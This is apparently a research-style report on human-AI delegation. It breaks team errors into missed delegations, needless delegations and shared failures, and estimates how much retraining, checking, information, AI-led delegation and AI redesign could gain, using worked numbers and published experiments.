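| Mostly shared failures | Neither party can answer the items | A better model or a better-trained person, new information, a third party, or no answer at all |

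Where the data allow it, the error counts should come from the expected or visible-information standard. Judging delegation by hindsight means counting ordinary bad luck as delegation errors, which no repair can remove.

### What a repair gains

Repairing a category of error can gain the team at most the size of that category, and the actual gain may be much smaller. In the 100-item example, the person and the AI would both fail on ten items. She kept six of these and handed over four. Suppose engineers retrain the AI so that it gets five of the ten right, and she still hands over 40% of those five. The AI then receives two of them, and the team gains two points. She keeps the other three and gets them wrong, but these are now missed delegations because the AI would have got them right.

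Teaching the person the same five items gains three points, because she answers 60% of them herself. She delegates the other two to the AI, which still gets them wrong. These become needless delegations, since she could now have answered them correctly.

| | Team right | Shared failures | Missed delegations | Needless delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 74 | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| AI learns five items | 76 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
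| Person learns the same five | 77 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| Both learn them | 79 | 5 | 11 | 5 |

If the AI learns to answer an item, the team's score rises only if the person hands that item over. If the person learns to answer it, the score rises only if she keeps it. Before paying for a better model, a team should therefore find out how many of the items the new model would newly answer already go to the AI. The team would gain five points if the AI learned the five items that the person handed over needlessly, but nothing if it learned five of the items that she keeps and gets right.

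The value of a repair also depends on which other repairs have been made. Handing everything to the AI would by itself raise the team's score from 74 to 75, and teaching the AI the five items would by itself raise it to 76. Doing both would raise it to 80, because that is what the AI scores alone once it has learned the items. If the person has learned the five items instead, handing everything to the AI would lower the team's score from 77 to 75, because the team would no longer use what she learned.

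These figures assume that she delegates as before. If she learns to recognise an item, she may also feel surer of it and keep it, which would remove the two new needless delegations. When the AI learns something, she won't know unless somebody tells her.

### Changing how often people delegate

A rule or a default can change the handover rate quickly, but it helps little if the person still can't tell which items to hand over. Although the person in the example made 11 missed delegations and only five needless ones, if she delegates more without getting better at choosing, she will hand over more of the items that only she can answer as well as more of those that only the AI can.

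Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, at her best rate she would delegate 86% of the items only the AI can answer and 79% of those only she can answer. The team would get about 75.5 right. She would avoid about eight missed delegations but add nearly seven needless ones. The explained rule in the poodle experiments had a similar result. Fügener and colleagues used it to persuade people to delegate many more pictures, but accuracy hardly rose. A rule works better when one party is better on nearly every item, or when nearly all delegation errors are of one type.

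Incentives are worth trying when a person knows which party would do better but has a reason to choose the other. For example, an employee who delegates to the AI saves effort, while the employer bears most of the consequences if the AI is wrong.

### When checking a delegated answer pays

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model such an employee. She can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. If she catches a mistake, she redoes the task. Checking pays when

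(1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ > C_v.

Here p_a and p_w are the AI's and the worker's chances of success, b is what the worker gains from a success, ℓ is what she loses from a failure, and C_w is her cost of doing the task. φ is the share of the AI's mistakes that she catches, and C_v is the cost of checking. The left side is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the value of redoing the task, times the chance that she notices the mistake.

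With the paper's default values, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and she gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. If doing the task herself takes 2.5 units of effort, redoing a task the AI got wrong is worth (8 + 6) × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, so catching every mistake would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 per task. A check that takes one unit of effort is therefore worthwhile only if it catches more than 36% of the AI's mistakes.

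The employer has more at stake than the worker. She gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears 30% of the worker's costs. The last row of the table is for a skilled checker, who does best by catching 58% of the AI's mistakes at a cost of 0.68.

| | Chance of success | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
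| Delegates and checks | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Checked delegation is best for both the skilled checker and her employer. Another worker catches only 9% of the AI's mistakes even with full effort. Checking isn't worthwhile for her, so she delegates without checking. She prefers this to doing the task herself, but it is the worst result for her employer. More information wouldn't change her choice, because she already judges her own ability and the AI's correctly. She would do the task herself if she had a larger personal stake, with her gain and loss adding up to more than 25 instead of 14.

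A better AI can make this worker's results worse. If the AI succeeded 55% of the time, she would do the task herself and succeed 75% of the time. If engineers raised the AI's success rate to 60%, she would find it worthwhile to delegate, and her success rate would fall to 60%. Huang and colleagues show more generally that improvements in AI can lower the value of some workers to their employer.

The main version of the model somewhat overstates the value of checking because it assumes that the worker is as likely to succeed on a task the AI has failed as on any other. In the 100-item example, the person is right on 70% of all items but 60% of those the AI gets wrong. Replacing the 75% in the formula with 60% raises the share of mistakes the worker must catch from 36% to 48%. The model also doesn't account for a checker rejecting a correct answer, which people receiving advice sometimes do.

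Checking can repair only needless delegations. In the 100-item example, checking every answer from the AI could therefore gain at most five points, or three if the person catches 60% of the mistakes, and would leave the 11 missed delegations unrepaired.

How much a person delegates is a poor measure of how well she supervises. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), a position paper, proposes tracking delegation moment by moment. It argues that people who delegate broadly but step in when something goes wrong may oversee an AI better than people who delegate little and inspect nothing. The paper doesn't test this claim, but the claim is consistent with the model, in which the skilled checker delegates everything and still succeeds most often.

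### Telling the delegator what each party does well

When people delegate the wrong items, information about each party's strengths may help them choose which items to delegate. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 240 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. The participants used a person's age, education, occupation and weekly working hours to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

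For each of 12 cases, participants rated how well suited they and the AI were to it, then decided whether to delegate it. Afterwards they classified all 12 cases themselves, including the delegated ones, so the study collected every answer needed to fully separate delegation errors from execution errors.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One saw how income varied with each feature, such as the share of people in an occupation who earned more than $50,000. Another saw how accurate the AI was for different values of each feature. A third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Compared with the control group, the results were:

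| Information shown | Team accuracy | Cases delegated, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Income data | +1.7 points | −0.85 |
| AI's accuracy | +2.5 points | +0.97 |
| Both | +7.2 points | +0.68 |

Only the 7.2-point gain was statistically significant, and it can't have come mainly from delegating more. An extra 0.68 cases out of 12 is less than 6%, so even if the AI had been 30 points more accurate than people, delegating that many at random would have gained less than two points. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to better choices about which cases to delegate.

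The income data could also have helped people answer the cases they kept, which would repair execution. The group that saw only those data gained just 1.7 points, so this effect was probably small. But that group also delegated fewer cases to the more accurate AI, which may have hidden some of the effect. Either kind of information might still be useful alone, because a study with about 60 people per group and 12 cases each could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

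The combination probably helped because a delegator has to compare the AI's chance of being right with her own. If she learns that the AI is accurate on sales staff, she still needs to know how hard they are for her to judge. The income data gave participants some idea of this, since it is easier to judge people in an occupation where nearly everyone earns less than $50,000 than in one that splits evenly.

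The plots in *Knowing (Not) to Know* worked differently, by making people doubt themselves. Estate agents who saw plots of how the AI used each feature of a flat delegated more flats and had far smaller errors overall. Nearly all of the improvement came from the flats they kept. Those flats contributed about €282,000 to the overall average error without the plots and €133,000 with them, calculated as the average error on kept flats multiplied by the share of flats kept. The delegated flats contributed about €53,000 without the plots and €50,000 with them.

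The plots seem to have repaired delegation but not execution. The agents had to decide whether to delegate one of the four flats before they saw any of its details, and when they priced that flat themselves, the plots made almost no difference to their error. The plots also raised the agents' trust in the AI by about one point on a seven-point scale. Higher trust accounted for about 31% of the increase in delegation but none of the improvement in their choice of which flats to delegate. Building trust may therefore correct how often people delegate, but not which items they delegate.

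In the loan experiment in the same article, explanations lowered people's confidence mainly when they thought the AI reasoned differently from them. Confidence barely changed among those who saw its reasoning as similar to their own, so an explanation may do little for a person who shares the AI's mistaken ideas.

The other limit is that explanations can make people doubt themselves too much. On the easier loans, people were already underconfident, and explanations lowered their confidence further. They did not delegate significantly more of those loans, but a stronger effect would lead them to delegate work they do well.

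The article suggests pairing explanations with training in AI literacy, a general understanding of what AI does well and badly. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* reports a finding by Pinski and others that people with more AI literacy delegate more in line with their own assessments. This helps only if those assessments are sound.

### Letting the AI delegate

If people can't learn to delegate well, the AI may be better at it. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) built an AI delegator that took people's abilities into account, unlike the AI in the poodle experiment, which used only its own scores. One part classified distorted photographs into 16 classes. Another part, trained on past human answers, predicted whether a person would classify each photograph correctly. The system handed over a photograph when it estimated that the person was more likely than the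 AI to classify it correctly.

In the experiment, 196 people each classified 20 pictures. One group knew that the AI had delegated its pictures to them, another received delegated pictures without being told, and a third received a random selection.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, random pictures | 67.1% |
| People, delegated pictures | 84.5% |
| People, delegated pictures, not told | 83.7% |
| AI, delegated pictures | 60% |
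| AI, all pictures | 75.8% |
| Team | 80.0% |

People scored higher on the delegated pictures largely because the AI chose ones that suited them. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to greater confidence, but they measured confidence after the task, and easier pictures would raise both confidence and scores. The team's 4.2-point gain over the AI alone is a fairer measure of the repair.

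That gain was small because the AI delegated little. People were 24.5 points more accurate than the AI on the delegated pictures, so a gain of 4.2 points implies that the AI handed over about 17% of the pictures. It kept the other 83% and was right on about 79% of them, so about 17 of the team's 20 points of error came from pictures it kept. By the same arithmetic, people working alone were right on about 64% of those pictures, so they could probably have corrected many of the AI's mistakes.

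The main limit of inversion is that an AI delegator can hand over only the mistakes it has some reason to suspect. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was distributed similarly over its right and wrong answers. Many wrong answers had high confidence and so never reached a person, which is one reason dividing the questions by confidence gained only 0.4 points.

Delegating the doubtful questions to people could even have lowered the score. Xu and colleagues selected 191 questions on which the AI was least confident, the kind that a system would delegate if it handed over questions when the AI was unsure. The AI answered 37.7% of them correctly, while unaided people answered 28.4% correctly.

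A fixed rule based on the type of question would not have helped much either. The human majority beat the AI on only one of the test's eight question sets, a set about spotting deception, by 50 right answers to 49. Sending each set to whichever party did better on it would have gained one right answer across 952 questions, compared with using the AI for every set.

Letting an AI delegate to people (inversion) raises the score only if people are right more often than the AI on the items it hands over. A team should therefore compare their accuracy on those items before letting the AI delegate.

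### Designing an AI for the person who delegates

The most accurate AI is not always the best one to delegate to. Greenwood and colleagues study how to design an AI for a person who sees only some features of each case, and so must delegate either all or none of the cases that look the same to them. The AI also has access to only some features, and its designer chooses what it does for each combination of those features.

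One example is an AI that books flights. If people never use it for business trips, because the right booking depends on company rules it doesn't know, the designer can drop business trips from its training. The AI may then get worse at booking business trips, but it can get better at booking the personal trips people use it for.

In a simple version with invented numbers, half of all trips are business trips, for which the right price limit is always $600. For personal trips, the right limit is $200 when fares are falling and $400 when they are rising, and the two are equally likely. Only the traveller knows what kind of trip it is, and only the AI knows where fares are heading. The traveller therefore sets $600 for business trips and $300 for personal trips. The table compares two designs by mean squared error, with prices in hundreds of dollars.

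| | Most accurate AI alone | AI designed for personal trips |
|---|---|---|
| Limit when fares fall | $400 | $200 |
| Limit when fares rise | $500 | $400 |
| AI's error on business trips | 2.5 | 10 |
| AI's error on personal trips | 2.5 | 0 |
| AI's error on all trips | 2.5 | 5 |
| Team's error | 0.5 | 0 |

The traveller's own error is 0 on business trips and 1 on personal trips. She never delegates to the first AI, because it does worse than her on both kinds of trip. The team's error of 0.5 is all execution error, so no rule or information about when to delegate would reduce it. The second AI is twice as bad overall, but she gives it only personal trips, and the team makes no errors.

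Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best design is computationally hard in general, although efficient methods exist for some versions of the problem, such as when the person or the AI sees only a few features. A practical alternative is to release an AI, see which cases people delegate to it, retrain it for those cases and repeat. In simulations, this often worked quite well but did not always find the best design. It would fail immediately in the flight example because nobody uses the first AI, so the designer would have no delegated cases to retrain it on.

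The participants in the poodle and flat-price experiments did not delegate as well as this model assumes. Before redesigning an AI around the cases people give it, the designer should check whether people are giving it the right ones.

### Repairing shared failures

Once someone has checked that the shared failures don't come from a faulty answer key, the team needs knowledge that neither party has used. This can come from a better model, more training for the person, or the user who set the task. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* describes a proposal by Lemmer and others for an AI that, when uncertain, asks a follow-up question or requests a rephrasing instead of answering. Similarly, asking for a sharper photograph might help the team identify a poodle that both parties would have missed.

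Sharing one party's knowledge with the other helps less on these items. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

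They also tried dividing each question into smaller ones. The AI answered the parts it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the AI combined the answers. People's accuracy rose by 10 points on questions about facts, 25 on long documents and 18 on very difficult academic questions. These gains are uncertain because each comes from at most 30 questions, but they suggest that a person and an AI who both fail on a whole question may each be able to answer part of it. Accuracy did not rise on questions about deception, perhaps because the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation and not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

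A third party can help if it doesn't fail on the same items, so a second AI is a doubtful choice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of 23 people and 16 AI agents in 24 question-answering games, recommends choosing which people and which AIs should work on each problem. Its mixed teams did better than their members did alone, but the questions were designed to exploit known weaknesses of AI, so people had more to contribute than they might elsewhere.

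The remaining option is to leave an item unanswered. If an unanswered item is a quarter as bad as a wrong answer, the team should give no answer whenever the better party's chance of error is above 25%. Suppose the 100-item team left 12 items unanswered, six of them shared failures and six that it would have got right. It would avoid six errors, and the 12 unanswered items would together be as bad as three. But the team can do this only for items that at least one party doubts, so it can't avoid errors when both parties are confident in a wrong answer.

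### An order of work

1. **Measure.** Record both parties' answers to every item and who handled it, and recover the missing human answers where the AI was wrong.
2. **Split.** Count the missed delegations, needless delegations and shared failures, and estimate how much of the delegation error is luck.
3. **Estimate each repair's gain.** For a lesson, count the items that would reach the party that learns. For a new handover rate, assume that the delegator gets no better at choosing. For checking, take the needless delegations and multiply by the share of mistakes the checker is likely to catch.
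4. **Test the most promising repair.** Assign people to it at random. In the first poodle study, the scores of people who could delegate had a standard deviation of about 10 points. With that much variation, a test needs about 175 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gain, and nearly 400 for a two-point gain.
5. **Split again.** After the AI in the 100-item example learned its five items, missed delegations rose from 11 to 14, and handing everything to the AI became worth four points instead of one.
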